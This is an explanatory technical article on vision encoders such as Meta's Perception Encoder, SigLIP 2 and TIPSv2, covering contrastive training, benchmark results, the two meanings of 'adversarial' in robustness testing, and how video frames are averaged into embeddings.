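# Vision encoders for vision-language models: what they must do and how their robustness is tested

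## What a vision encoder does and what is asked of it

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image or video into vectors (ordered lists of numbers) for other models to use. A digital photograph is already made of numbers, but they record only how much red, green and blue light fell on each point. If someone photographs a cat, then takes a step to the left and photographs it again, the numbers at most points may change. A good encoder gives both photographs similar vectors and gives a photograph of a dog a rather different one. Software that sorts photographs, outlines objects in a video or answers questions about a scanned invoice usually works from such vectors.

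Developers train an encoder once, at great expense, and then reuse it in many systems. Meta's Perception Encoder (PE), a family of models released in April 2025, is a good example because Meta published its dimensions and training recipe along with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### One image, step by step

The largest PE model takes a picture of 448 by 448 pixels, or 602,112 numbers at three colour values per pixel. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches.

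The encoder multiplies the 588 numbers in each patch (14 × 14 × 3) by a matrix, the same one for every patch, to get a vector of 1,536 numbers called a patch token. Cutting up the image loses the arrangement of the patches, so the encoder has to restore it. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods together. It adds a learned vector for each grid position to the token at that position, and it rotates vectors so that the distance between two patches affects every interaction between their tokens.

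The tokens then pass through a stack of 50 layers. This design is called a vision transformer because it applies the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to patches instead of words. Each layer has two steps. In the first, attention, the layer computes for every token a weight for each of the 1,024 tokens and mixes their contents in those proportions. The weights depend on the tokens themselves, so a token on the cat's ear can draw heavily on the whiskers and hardly at all on the sofa. That makes about a million weights for the whole picture, and PE computes 16 such sets in every layer. In the second step, a small network transforms each token separately. After 50 layers, the token for row 5, column 9 still belongs to that position, but its contents now also depend on the rest of the picture.

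An embedding is a vector that represents an image, part of an image or a text, with similar things given vectors that are close together. Many uses need a single vector for the whole image, called a global embedding. PE makes this by attention pooling, in which one more attention block weighs the 1,024 tokens and combines them into one vector of 1,280 numbers. A second network, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training makes the image and text vectors comparable by pulling matching pairs together and pushing mismatched pairs apart.

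Different tasks use different parts of the encoder's output. A classifier can work from the global embedding alone. In zero-shot classification, the program embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's, with no training on those classes. A detector, which must draw a box around each object, needs the patch tokens because each one still corresponds to a place in the image. A vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also receives the encoder's output and answers in text, usually takes the patch tokens too. A small network called a projector first converts them into the form the language model accepts, and the language model then processes them alongside the words of the question.

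The patch tokens contain nearly 1.6 million numbers, more than the picture itself. The global embedding has one number for every 470 in the picture, so it cannot fully record any but the simplest scenes.

### What the encoder drops stays dropped

A vision-language model can be written as *g(f(x))*, where *x* is the image, *f* is the encoder and *g* is everything after it. If two images *x* and *x′* give the same encoder output, so that *f(x) = f(x′)*, then *g(f(x)) = g(f(x′))*, whatever *g* is. For example, if two invoices differ in one digit and the encoder gives both the same tokens, the system must give the same answer when asked about that digit, however large its language model is, so it can be right about at most one invoice.

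The encoder outputs so many numbers that two different images rarely produce identical tokens. The more common failure is that the tokens differ, but so slightly or in such a complicated way that the later network has not learned to use the difference. More training can sometimes fix this. The argument also applies only to everything the encoder passes on, taken together, and some developers have it pass on more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of VLMs from Alibaba, describes feeding tokens from several of the encoder's layers into the language model.

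Bolya and colleagues tested how much the choice of encoder matters by attaching a range of encoders to the same language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each through a fresh projector. They left the encoders unchanged and trained the projector first, then the projector and language model together, on the same data every time. On four tests of reading charts, documents and diagrams, the system averaged 30.0 per cent with DINOv2-g, an encoder trained on images without any text, and 72.4 per cent with the version of PE that Meta had tuned for language models. On a test of whether a given object is present in a photograph, the scores were much closer, at 88.6 and 90.1. DINOv2's tokens evidently conveyed which objects were present, but conveyed lettering badly or in a form the language model could not use. Replacing Llama with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved the two reading averages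 only to 31.3 and 72.9.

Meta was comparing its own product, and it had already trained that version of PE on documents alongside a smaller Llama, so the 42-point gap is weak evidence of which architecture is better. The gap does show that an 8-billion-parameter language model could not make up for information missing from the tokens.

Results from outside Meta point the same way. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine best pairings of encoder and language model all used some version of SigLIP 2, an encoder family from Google. With the language model held fixed, a mid-sized SigLIP 2 that takes 512-pixel images in 1,024 patches scored 26.22 on document questions, and one that takes 224-pixel images in 256 patches scored 15.73. Their averages over all eleven tests were much closer, at 54.97 and 53.12. The gap on documents arises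 because shrinking a page removes detail before the encoder processes it. An A4 page shrunk to 224 pixels across has about one pixel per millimetre, which leaves a lower-case letter two pixels tall.

### Encoders in current systems

Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", Meta's SAM 3 finds and outlines every instance in an image or short video (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). Its detector finds the objects in each frame, and its tracker follows them from frame to frame. Both take their input from a single vision encoder, the Perception Encoder (PE). The team trained PE first and the detector next, then froze PE's weights while training the tracker. Changing PE at that stage could have degraded the features the detector relied on.

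VLM developers differ in how much they change the encoders they adopt. Google's Gemma 3 uses a frozen SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) contrasts it with InternVL3-14B, whose developers trained its InternViT encoder jointly with the language model. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba started from Google's published SigLIP 2 weights and continued training them on images of varying size. Until then, the Qwen series had used a custom vision transformer, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). The encoder in Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL also began as SigLIP, according to *VTCBench* (2025). Products from three companies therefore use encoders from the same Google line, and all of them started with any gaps left by its training.

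Models also differ in how many tokens they use for an image, which matters because every token takes up room in the language model's context. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two group of patch features into one token. An image of 896 by 896 pixels, split into 16-pixel patches, makes a grid of 56 by 56, or 3,136 patches, which the merger reduces to 784 tokens. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, uses 14-pixel patches and produces 1,024 tokens for the same image. *Qianfan-VL* (2025), a report on Baidu's models, describes a system that cuts large images into as many as 12 tiles of 448 pixels, with 256 tokens for each tile, and adds a reduced view of the whole image. If the reduced view uses as many tokens as a tile, an image cut into 12 tiles takes up about 3,300 tokens.

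The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model is an exception because it has no vision encoder. It multiplies each 48-by-48-pixel square of an image by one large matrix and passes the result to the language model. Most of the Gemma 4 models instead use frozen encoders of 150 or 550 million parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the 12-billion-parameter model a score of 88.4 on questions about infographics, against 89.3 for a Gemma 4 model with the larger encoder. The two language models also differ, so the scores don't show how much the encoder contributed.

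A vision-language model without a separate vision encoder still has to do the encoder's job. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that interfering with the image tokens at successive depths of one such model strongly affected its output through layer 22, near the midpoint of the network. The paper concludes that the early-to-middle layers act as an implicit encoder. The interventions show that these layers are necessary, but the paper leaves testing whether they are sufficient to later work.

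### What Meta asked of an encoder

Meta's *Advancing AI systems through progress in perception, localization, and reasoning* (2025), which announced PE on 17 April, lists what a vision encoder should do. The encoder should connect vision and language, perform well on both images and videos, and recognise a broad range of concepts while still distinguishing things that look nearly alike, such as species of animals. It should also be robust in "challenging and potentially adversarial conditions".

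Linking images to text and handling video are both matters of design. The link comes from placing a picture and its description close together in a shared embedding space, which allows search by text and classification without examples. For video, PE encodes eight frames as separate images and averages the results.

Breadth and fine discrimination are harder to achieve together, since a model has to recognise thousands of categories and also tell similar ones apart. Bolya and colleagues tested both at once with iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs in 2,101 narrow classes. With no training on those classes, the largest PE model identified the right one only 41.1 per cent of the time, though the best competing encoder, a SigLIP 2 model, reached 31.5 per cent.

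Meta's list should also include local detail. Detection requires knowing where an object stops, and depth estimation, which assigns to each point its distance from the camera, requires it even more. For these tasks each patch token must describe its own square faithfully. Contrastive training does not directly optimize for this, because it compares one vector for the whole picture with one caption, and captions seldom describe where things are. Bolya and colleagues found that the tokens from PE's last layer had lost much of their spatial order, so they tuned a separate version, PE-spatial, as they had tuned PE-lang for language models. They call the original PE-core. The single encoder Meta announced is therefore three sets of weights in practice, and a developer has to choose which requirements matter most.

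### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The last item on Meta's list uses the word "adversarial", which researchers use for two quite different things and Meta did not define in the post. The post includes three hard cases, all scenes that nobody tampered with: a stingray buried under the sea floor, a tiny goldfinch in the background of a picture, and an agouti, a South American rodent, running past a night-vision camera.

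In a 2021 paper, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave the name "natural adversarial examples" to unaltered photographs selected because models get them wrong. The best-known collection is ImageNet-A. The only "adversary" is the person who chose the photographs, who made the selection before anyone built the encoder under test, so every new model is tested on the same pictures.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make the model fail. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate, for each of the 602,112 colour values in a 448×448 image, whether raising or lowering it pushes the output towards a wrong answer. They then shift each value slightly in its harmful direction, within a fixed limit, and often repeat the process several times. The picture may look unchanged to a person. PE's weights are free to download, so anyone can attack it this way.

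Accuracy on hard photographs is an average over a fixed set of pictures. Resistance to perturbations depends on the worst picture that an attacker, searching against that particular model, can find very close to each original. A better encoder can therefore become steadily more accurate on hard photographs while its resistance to perturbations stays near zero, because the accuracy test does not search for those altered pictures.

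The "ImageNet Adversarial" column in the results table of PE's report gives results on ordinary photographs, without computed perturbations. Bolya and colleagues cite the Hendrycks paper for it, and Meta's model card for PE lists the same figures for each model size under the label "IN-A".

The same caution applies to the word "robustness" in the report. The headline figure of 86.6 for "zero-shot ImageNet robustness" is the unweighted mean of PE's accuracy on six image sets. One is the standard ImageNet test, and the others include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in odd positions. The figure is a good measure of how well PE handles unfamiliar kinds of image, but it doesn't measure resistance to attack, because none of the six sets contains images altered by an attacker.

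## Learning to match images with text

Perception Encoder learned mainly by matching images with captions. Meta gave it a batch of each and adjusted its weights until it could tell which caption belonged to which image. OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) popularized this method in 2021, and most image-text encoders still use some form of it.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to write out each image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Training the model to match images with their captions instead made learning another four times as efficient. Nobody could guess from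 a photo of a spaniel by the sea that its caption is "Bella at the coast, finally!" Picking that caption out from others about cars and wedding cakes is much easier, and still requires recognising the sea.

### The contrastive loss

Each training step uses a batch of *N* matching image-text pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each text. The model scales the vectors to length 1 and takes the dot product of image *i*'s vector and text *j*'s vector to get their cosine similarity, *sᵢⱼ*. This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarities for a batch form an *N* by *N* table, with the matching pairs on the diagonal.

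The loss is the quantity that training tries to lower. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) writes its two halves as follows:

L(image) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

L(text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

In the first line, the fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image *i*, out of all the texts in the batch. The second line does the same for each text, out of all the images. CLIP minimises the average of the two lines. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

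If every match in a batch of three image-text pairs has similarity 0.30 and every mismatch 0.20, then at a temperature of 0.1 the exponents are 3 and 2, and the matching text gets a probability of exp(3) / (exp(3) + 2 exp(2)) = 20.1 / 34.9, or 0.58. At 0.01 the exponents are 30 and 20, and the probability is 0.9999. The loss falls from 0.55 to 0.0001 even though the embeddings are the same. Training at 0.1 therefore still pulls each match closer and pushes each mismatch away, while training at 0.01 has almost nothing left to correct in this batch.

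CLIP needs a low temperature because cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1. With a temperature of 1 and CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs, the right text would get a probability of only 0.0002 even if every match scored 1 and every mismatch −1, which no set of vectors could achieve. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature along with the weights, starting at 0.07. They kept it from going below 0.01 because training became unstable without a limit.

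A larger batch also makes matching harder. If the right text has a similarity of 0.30 to the image, every other text has 0.20, and the temperature is 0.01, the right text has a probability of 0.9999 against two competitors but only 0.40 against 32,767. Real mismatches vary, and most would score below 0.20, but a larger batch is more likely to contain a few captions that nearly fit, which researchers call hard negatives.

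### One yes-or-no decision per pair

Google's SigLIP encoders, released in 2023, replaced the competition among captions with a separate decision for each possible pair. As Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *SigLIP 2*, the model combines every image in the batch with every text and learns by logistic regression to say whether the two match. In the same notation, the loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t sᵢⱼ + b) )

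Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The label *zᵢⱼ* is 1 for a true pair and −1 for every other combination. During training, the model learns the scale *t*, which plays the same role as 1/τ, and the offset *b*, which sets how similar an image and a text must be to count as a match.

With *t* at 100 and *b* at −25, the model makes nine decisions for the three-pair batch. It gives each true pair a 0.993 probability of being a match and each of the six false pairs a probability of 0.007. These values would be the same in a batch of any size, because no pair's probability depends on another pair. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits this change with steadier training and easier scaling. The batch still determines which mismatched pairs the model trains on, however. SigLIP 2 uses batches of about 32,000 pairs, so it makes over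 a billion decisions per step, and nearly all of them should be "no".

### Classification and retrieval with the same embeddings

After training, the table of similarities also works for new images and texts. For zero-shot classification, the texts are the class names. Radford and colleagues put each name into several hand-written templates and averaged the resulting embeddings to get one vector per class. Temperature has no effect at this stage because it does not change which class is nearest to the image. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

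Retrieval works in the same way, with the whole collection in place of the list of classes. To search photographs by description, a program embeds all the photographs once, embeds the query and returns the nearest photograph. Researchers usually report recall at 1, the share of searches in which the top result is correct. On COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, CLIP's large model found the right photograph for 36.5 per cent of captions. A SigLIP 2 model of about the same size, which also divides the picture into 256 patches, found it for 54.7 per cent. The SigLIP 2 model also had higher zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, at 82.5 per cent compared with 75.5 per cent for CLIP.

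### Where the pairs come from

Captions on the web are free, but they cover subjects unevenly, and many have little to do with the image. Radford and colleagues found existing collections too small. One had 100 million photographs, but only 15 million had titles or descriptions in English. They instead searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from the words that appear at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query, which kept common subjects from dominating the resulting 400 million pairs.

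Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this balancing in *Xray-Visual Models*, which describes a family of encoders that Meta trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Drawing fewer pairs with common words and more with rare ones raised the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier, trained on the frozen features, from 65.4 to 72.7 per cent. Removing pairs that an earlier model scored as badly matched and slightly softening the training labels together brought a smaller gain, from 71.7 to 72.8 per cent.

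Developers also choose their data to suit different users. Meta curated PE's training data with MetaCLIP, a method that uses only the text. Google trained SigLIP 2 on 10 billion images with 12 billion texts in 109 languages, and took 90 per cent of the pairs from English pages. On a multilingual retrieval test, a mid-sized SigLIP 2 found the right image for 48.4 per cent of texts, compared with 17.8 per cent for the first SigLIP at the same size and resolution.

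### PE's recipe, change by change

Bolya and colleagues developed PE's recipe on a model of about 300 million parameters before scaling it up. They started from a standard CLIP setup with 224-pixel images, a batch of 32,000 and 12 billion samples, drawn repeatedly from a fixed set of 2.3 billion pairs. They then made eight cumulative changes, keeping the computing budget roughly constant. The table gives the gains in percentage points on ImageNet and on the average of the six image sets behind the "robustness" figure. A dash means their text gives no number for that gain.

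| Change, in order | ImageNet | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive resolution | about level, at half the computation | about level |
| Batch of 64,000; 24 billion samples seen | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| LAMB optimiser with a higher learning rate | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Final stage at 336 pixels | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Rotary position embedding | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Attention pooling | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Data augmentation | – | +0.7 |
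| Mask regularisation | – | – |

Progressive resolution means training on small images first, then larger ones. A 98-pixel image has 49 patches, a 154-pixel image 121 and a 224-pixel image 256. Bolya and colleagues gave each size a third of the samples, which brought the average down to 142 patches. The model can learn what a bus looks like from a small image and needs larger ones only for finer detail.

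They used the saving to double the batch size from 32,000 to 64,000 and the number of training samples to 24 billion, or about ten passes through the data. A larger batch contains more hard negatives. In the earlier example, with a temperature of 0.01, doubling the batch from 32,768 to 65,536 lowers the probability of the right text from 0.40 to 0.25, so the embeddings must separate matching from non-matching pairs more clearly to reach the same loss. Repeated passes are useful in contrastive training because an image is compared with a different set of captions on every pass. The reported gain doesn't separate the effect of the larger batch from that of the additional samples.

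An optimiser is the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights. The optimiser LAMB scales the change to each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights, which keeps training stable when the batch is very large. With LAMB, Bolya and colleagues could use a learning rate four times as high. They found that a high rate at the start of training was important for the model to adapt when the image size changed.

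The fourth change added two billion samples at 336 pixels, where each image makes 576 patches. To make room for them, the team cut the samples at 224 pixels from eight billion to four billion and moved the other two billion to the 98-pixel stage. The average score on the six tests rose almost three times as much as the ImageNet score, probably because extra patches help most with small or oddly placed objects.

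PE uses rotary position embedding, the rotation described earlier, alongside learned position vectors. These vectors have to be stretched every time the grid grows, from 7 by 7 at the first stage to 24 by 24 at the last. The rotation helps the model handle sizes it has seen less often.

The baseline made its global embedding from a class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Attention pooling collects this information in a separate block at the end instead. Bolya and colleagues kept the class token as an input to that block in their smaller models, where it helped.

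Data augmentation alters the training images at random. PE's version crops them heavily, varies brightness and colour, and flips some of them left to right. A caption often mentions something that a crop has cut off, so the model has to use the whole caption rather than just its most obvious word. Changes in brightness help with dark photographs and documents. The score on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions, rose by 2.4 points. Flipping reverses any text in an image, but it does not seem to have harmed reading. On a retrieval test that depends on reading words in photographs, the largest PE model scored 78.8 with normal images and 78.7 with mirrored ones, while SigLIP 2 fell from 78.8 to 76.9.

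For mask regularisation, the team copied a sixteenth of each batch and hid some of the patches in the copies. The model had to use the surrounding picture to produce the same tokens for the hidden patches as it did when it could see them. The team left the copies out of the matching task because training on incomplete images there might have changed how the model handled complete ones.

The stated gains add up to 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.7 on the six-test average. Since ImageNet is one of the six, the other five must have improved by more than 5.7 points on average. A team that tracked only ImageNet would have seen gains of 0.3 points and might have dropped some of the most useful changes. The gains depend on the order of the changes, because each one was added to a model that already had the earlier ones.

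Some gains may also depend on the data. Mishra and colleagues tried attention pooling and rotary position embedding in their encoder and saw no significant gain from either. They suggest that their larger data set made the changes unnecessary. They describe it as eight times the size of PE's, but by the totals in the two papers, 15 billion and 5.4 billion pairs, it is less than three times as large. They also don't say which tests they used, and if they used only ImageNet, they could easily have missed gains of 0.3.

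### The full-size model

For the largest PE model, Meta raised the number of image-text pairs to 5.4 billion and the batch size to 131,000. Training ran for 86 billion samples, or about 16 passes through the pairs. The vision encoder has 1.88 billion parameters and the text encoder has 0.47 billion. Bolya and colleagues tried a larger text encoder and found no benefit.

Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 CLIP models on each of two data sets, combining five sizes of vision encoder with six of text encoder. For most vision encoders, accuracy rose as the text encoder grew, reached a peak and then fell. A standard model with 86 million vision and 63 million text parameters averaged 37.7 per cent across 30 zero-shot tasks, while one with the same vision encoder and only 18 million text parameters averaged 38.1.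 The larger text encoders were overfitting, meaning that they had learned the training captions too closely. Applying stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the text encoder alone removed the problem. The data sets held only 3 million and 12 million pairs, though, and on the larger one accuracy did not decline with the biggest vision encoder. The result fits Meta's choice, but overfitting on 12 million pairs may have little bearing on a model trained on 5.4 billion.

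On iNaturalist, a wildlife test, the largest PE model scored 41.1 per cent and the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 31.5. The PE model has 1.9 billion vision parameters and the SigLIP 2 model has 1.1 billion, but size does not explain the gap. With about 300 million parameters each, PE scored 35.3 and SigLIP 2 scored 26.7, even though SigLIP 2 used larger images. With about 90 million each, the scores were 25.9 and 16.9. The cause must be the data or the training recipe, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

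PE and SigLIP 2 are closer on the broader fine-grained tests than their averages suggest. Across eight tests covering food, flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, countries, scenes and satellite images, PE averaged 83.7 and SigLIP 2 averaged 81.0. SigLIP 2 was ahead on five, mostly by a small margin. PE's lead comes largely from the test of identifying which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, where it scored 57.6 against SigLIP 2's 40.1. Without that test, the averages would be about 87.5 and 86.9.

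On COCO, PE found the right photograph for 58.1 per cent of captions and the right caption for 75.4 per cent of photographs, against 56.1 and 72.8 for SigLIP 2. On Flickr30k, a similar collection, the two were nearly equal, with 85.7 and 96.2 for PE against 86.0 and 95.4 for SigLIP 2. When PE had been trained only on billions of image-text pairs from the web, it trailed SigLIP 2 on all four measures. Its lead in retrieval came from Meta's later fine-tuning on a relatively small set of videos with carefully written captions.

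### What one caption per image leaves out

The contrastive loss compares whole images with whole captions, so training teaches the encoders to capture information only if it helps match each image with its caption among the others in the batch. Several important kinds of information seldom help with this.

Learning to match images with captions may give a model little reason to count. Suppose a photograph and its caption both show three dogs on a beach. If no other caption in the batch mentions dogs on a beach, a model can match the pair with high confidence by recognising only the dogs and the beach. Counting the dogs would lower the loss only if the batch also held a near-copy of the pair with a different number of dogs. If one pair in a million were such a near-copy, a batch of 131,000 pairs would include one about 12 per cent of the time.

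Word order also matters little in most batches. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" describe different scenes, but a random batch will rarely contain both. When Radford and colleagues measured the fourfold gain from matching, they were encoding text as a bag of words, which gives those two captions the same vector. The image encoder still learned to recognise ImageNet's classes. This shows that a model can do well at matching without learning the relations between objects. It doesn't prove that CLIP ignores those relations, because CLIP's final text encoder takes word order into account.

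*TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, measured how well CLIP's patch tokens identify what is at each position in an image. The researchers trained a CLIP model and labeled each image region with the class name whose embedding was nearest to the region's patch token. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes, and 100 is perfect. CLIP scored 4.3. Training the same design on the same images with an additional target for every patch raised the score to 22.9. CLIP's patch tokens had contributed to a global embedding that matched captions well, but training had never required any single token to match the name of the thing it showed.

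Better captions can supply only some of what is missing. Cao and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to write detailed descriptions that mentioned an animal's pose, the season or the fact that a picture was a cartoon. Training on these alone worked worse than training on shorter captions. A long description contains so many clues that the model needs only a few of them to pick out the right image, which makes the batch as easy as the three-pair example at a temperature of 0.01. Switching at random between the detailed captions and simpler ones worked better, and raised the share of Flickr30k captions for which the model found the right photograph from 81.7 to 85.4 per cent.

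### How newer encoders changed the recipe

Since CLIP, developers have mostly kept the matching task and added others. SigLIP 2 set the pattern in 2025. During training, Google attached a small text decoder to the patch tokens and had it caption the image, predict the box around an object described by a phrase, and describe the contents of a given box. The decoder cannot predict a box from a vector that records only "dog" and "beach", so the encoder must also record where objects are. For the last fifth of training, Google added two more tasks that compare features within the image and do not use text. It then discarded the decoder, so a SigLIP 2 encoder has the same architecture as the original SigLIP encoder and can replace it directly.

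SigLIP 2 remains a common starting point. The sigmoid training method also carries over to other kinds of input. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) uses it to train a single set of weights to encode images, video and audio.

TIPSv2 combines the contrastive loss with patch-level targets from the start. It makes two global embeddings for each image and matches one with the original web text and the other with the synthetic captions. This way, a single vector doesn't have to fit both web text, which often names a specific object, and synthetic captions, which describe the scene better. Cao and colleagues trained their largest model on 116 million images, about a forty-seventh as many as PE used, in two days on 512 of Google's processors.

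| Test | TIPSv2 | PE | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the vision encoder | 1.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.1 billion |
| COCO, photograph from caption | 60.7 | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| COCO, caption from photograph | 75.7 | 75.4 | 72.8 |
| Flickr30k, photograph from caption | 85.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| Flickr30k, caption from photograph | 95.1 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 |

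TIPSv2 therefore matches or beats models that take far more compute at connecting pictures with full sentences, but it is nearly five points behind PE at classifying ImageNet images. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to their focus on general-purpose ability. The amount of training data may also matter, because ImageNet includes many dog breeds and other narrow categories, and an encoder that has seen fewer images has had fewer chances to learn their names.

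Meta's Xray-Visual instead used much more data, either 10 or 15 billion image-text pairs (the paper gives both figures). Its encoder first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images, then to predict hashtags, and only then to match images with text. Mishra and colleagues also replaced the usual text encoder with a frozen language model of one billion parameters. In a comparison of two models with the same size of vision encoder, this raised the share of COCO captions matched to the right photograph from 31.1 to 37.1 per cent, but lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 79.2 to 77.1 per cent. A language model represents long sentences well, which helps little when the text is only a class name.

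The comparison behind Mishra and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art zero-shot results is weak. Their best Xray-Visual model in that comparison has 832 million parameters and scored 83.3 on ImageNet, against 83.1 for a PE model with about 300 million. The comparison leaves out the largest PE, which scores 85.4. It also lists the smaller PE's COCO scores as 54.2 and 72.8, but Bolya and colleagues report 57.1 and 75.9, and the same higher scores appear in another table of the Xray-Visual paper. With the higher scores, the smaller PE beats both Xray-Visual models on COCO.

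The stronger evidence for Xray-Visual comes from Meta's own products. One internal test asks whether an Instagram video and an advertisement are about similar things, using human judgements as the answer. Guessing would score 50, and a perfect score is 100. Xray-Visual scored 67.0, a PE model of similar size 56.1 and the largest PE 63.2. Outsiders cannot repeat the test, and Xray-Visual had an advantage because it was trained on posts from the same platforms. Even so, it scored 11 points higher than the smaller PE, which performs almost equally on ImageNet but did little better than chance here.

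## Encoding video as well as still images

Photographs on the web often come with text that describes them. Videos usually have only a title and perhaps a description, which may describe little of what happens in them, and careful captions written by people are even rarer. Training on video also takes more computation because each example has many frames. Bolya and colleagues therefore trained PE on billions of captioned images first and used video only in a short final stage. They built a pipeline of models to write enough captions for that stage.

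### Captions for 22 million videos

The first captioner was an early version of the Perception Language Model (PLM), which joins the image-only PE to a Llama language model. The team trained it on 64.7 million images and videos, including charts, documents and first-person footage.

The team then ran this captioner on 265,000 videos and asked people to correct the results by deleting mistakes and adding missing actions. In one clip of someone making a cake, the caption included a spoon in the person's hand, and the annotator deleted that detail. Further training on the corrected captions raised the captioner's accuracy from 51.9 to 71.1 per cent on one captioning test and from 65.1 to 79.4 per cent on another.

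In the last step, a text-only Llama model with 70 billion parameters merged three sources into one short caption: PLM's description of the video, another model's captions of single frames, and the video's own title and description. The title may give a name, such as that of a dance or festival, that no captioner could work out from the pictures.

The team used this pipeline to caption 22 million videos, then fine-tuned PE on them with the same contrastive loss as before. At eight frames per video, that is 176 million frames, about 0.2 per cent of the 86 billion image samples that PE had already processed.

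Meta released part of the material as the PE Video Dataset, which has about a million clips averaging 17 seconds. People corrected the captions of about 120,000 clips, chosen for having the most motion. The team trained the captioner on 105,000 of these and kept 15,000 as a retrieval test, where the largest PE model found the right video for 77.0 per cent of captions and the largest SigLIP 2 model for 62.5 per cent. The test probably favours PE, because the test captions are corrected versions of output from the captioner that also supplied PE's training captions.

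Bolya and colleagues measured what each source of text contributed by fine-tuning an unfinished PE on 17 million of the videos. Without video training, it averaged 50.9 on zero-shot video tests. Training with titles and descriptions alone raised the average to 56.0, adding PLM's captions raised it to 60.9, and adding the frame captions raised it to 61.6. Titles and descriptions improved both action naming and retrieval, the matching of videos with captions. PLM's captions barely changed the action-naming scores but raised retrieval by 8.6 points in one direction and 11.5 in the other.

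The human corrections made little difference at this stage. Training the captioner without them lowered the average only from 61.6 to 60.9, although they had improved the captioner itself by 14 to 19 points on two tests. The merging step may explain this, since a short summary leaves out many of the details that the annotators had fixed.

### Gains on video and on photographs

Bolya and colleagues compared PE with two encoders designed for video. InternVideo2 uses attention across time, so a token from one frame can draw on tokens from the others. VideoPrism is a Google model trained on 619 million video clips. The table gives zero-shot scores from their report, averaged over five sets of labelled clips for classification and three collections for retrieval, both from text to video and from video to text.

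| Model | Frames used | Training videos | Classification average | Retrieval average | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, largest | 8 | none | 68.2 | 46.6 | 69.8 |
| PE, images only | 8 | none | 70.9 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| PE, after video | 8 | 22 million | 74.8 | 58.7 | 76.9 |
| InternVideo2 | 8 | 102 million | 70.7 | 59.9 | 73.1 |
| VideoPrism | 16 | 619 million | – | – | 76.4 |

PE passed InternVideo2 on classification with about a fifth as many training videos, although PE is nearly twice as large and takes 448-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones. InternVideo2's lead in retrieval comes entirely from ActivityNet, a collection of longer videos that tend to show several events in sequence. PE is about half a point ahead on the other two collections.

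The version of PE trained only on images matched InternVideo2 on Kinetics-400, a set of clips labelled with 400 human actions. Most of those actions must therefore be recognisable from a few still frames. Three of the five classification sets are versions of Kinetics, so the classification average mostly measures how well a model recognises actions from their setting, objects and poses.

Average scores on photographs rose too, from 82.7 to 83.7 for fine-grained classification and from 74.9 to 78.9 for image retrieval. Bolya and colleagues credit the detail in the synthetic captions. If they are right, detailed captions of still images might have raised scores as much, and Google researchers did improve retrieval that way in TIPSv2. We can't tell from this comparison whether the video itself helped.

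### Why the average ignores order

PE turns a video into one vector by encoding eight evenly spaced frames separately and averaging their embeddings:

v = (1/8) [ f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x₈) ]

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If *x₁* to *x₈* come from a clip of a door opening, playing the clip backwards supplies *x₈* to *x₁*, which add up to the same *v*. In practice, sampling the reversed clip may pick slightly different frames, so the two sums may differ slightly, but that difference is unrelated to the direction of play.

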